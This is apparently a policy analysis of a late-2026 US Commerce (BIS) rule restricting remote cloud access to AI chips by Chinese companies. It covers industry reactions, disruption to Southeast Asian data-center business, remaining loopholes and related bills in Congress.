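The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, began its comments on the framework by accepting that export controls are an important national security tool. Early complaints about the November rule also concern its terms more than its purpose. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. Operators may also have to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which could leave some chips idle.

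A more serious complaint is about how BIS treats past conduct. For 17 years, companies could read BIS's published opinions and conclude that renting out computing power was legal. Morrison Foerster finds that BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. BIS can fairly change its policy for the future, and the 90 days make some allowance for existing contracts, but punishing companies for relying on its own advice would be much harder to justify.

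BIS also issued the rule without asking for comments first. Johnson notes that the agency relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Some speed was reasonable, because a long comment period would have given Chinese companies time to stock up on chips. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS less than a month to make changes before the deadline for existing services.

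The rule has already disrupted business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings, reports that companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Only shipments already in transit on November 19 could still go ahead under the old rules, and they have to arrive by December 21. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not ship servers already on order. They also cite reports that some operators who had signed up Chinese customers are trying to sell their chips, and that lenders have paused financing for related projects.

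Some of this disruption is intentional, since the administration wanted Chinese companies to lose access. But the halt in shipments also affects Malaysian and Thai buyers with no Chinese customers, at least until they get licenses. The administration wants to tie these buyers to American technology, and Huawei was already courting Malaysia. BIS could limit the damage by approving low-risk buyers quickly.

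### What the rule leaves open

Supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule, but their praise implies that it came late. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years. The rule came four years after BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China. The Biden administration did little about remote access except for very large training runs, and the Trump administration took another eighteen months to issue the rule after it stopped enforcing that limit. Any models that Chinese companies trained on rented chips in the meantime are beyond the reach of export controls.

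Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS's new requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States. American officials can inspect or shut down a data center in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia. But if the danger is that Chinese companies will train advanced models on American chips, the location of the chips makes little difference.

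Chinese companies can also stay below the threshold by splitting their rentals among operators. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 in total, while each operator stays under 12 million TPP. It could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, since each site can serve different users. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and small separate sites would suit that plan.

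Smugglers can move to a sixth country. After BIS imposed its first controls in 2022, it saw Chinese companies adapt in a similar way by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The commerce secretary's power to add countries is a reasonable response, but officials can use it only after they notice the new route.

BIS also tightened a control on companies that might design their own AI chips. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that any advanced processor they handle is a restricted AI chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from a leading factory through a front company in Singapore, but it also makes ordering harder for genuine Singaporean designers.

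Three bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over remote access, which could let it regulate Chinese customers of data centers in the United States. It would also make the control harder for a later administration to drop. Nanos and colleagues listed it among forthcoming legislation on December 4. The Chip Security Act, which includes location or inventory checks, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, were due to become part of the annual defense bill, which Congress had not passed by December 5.
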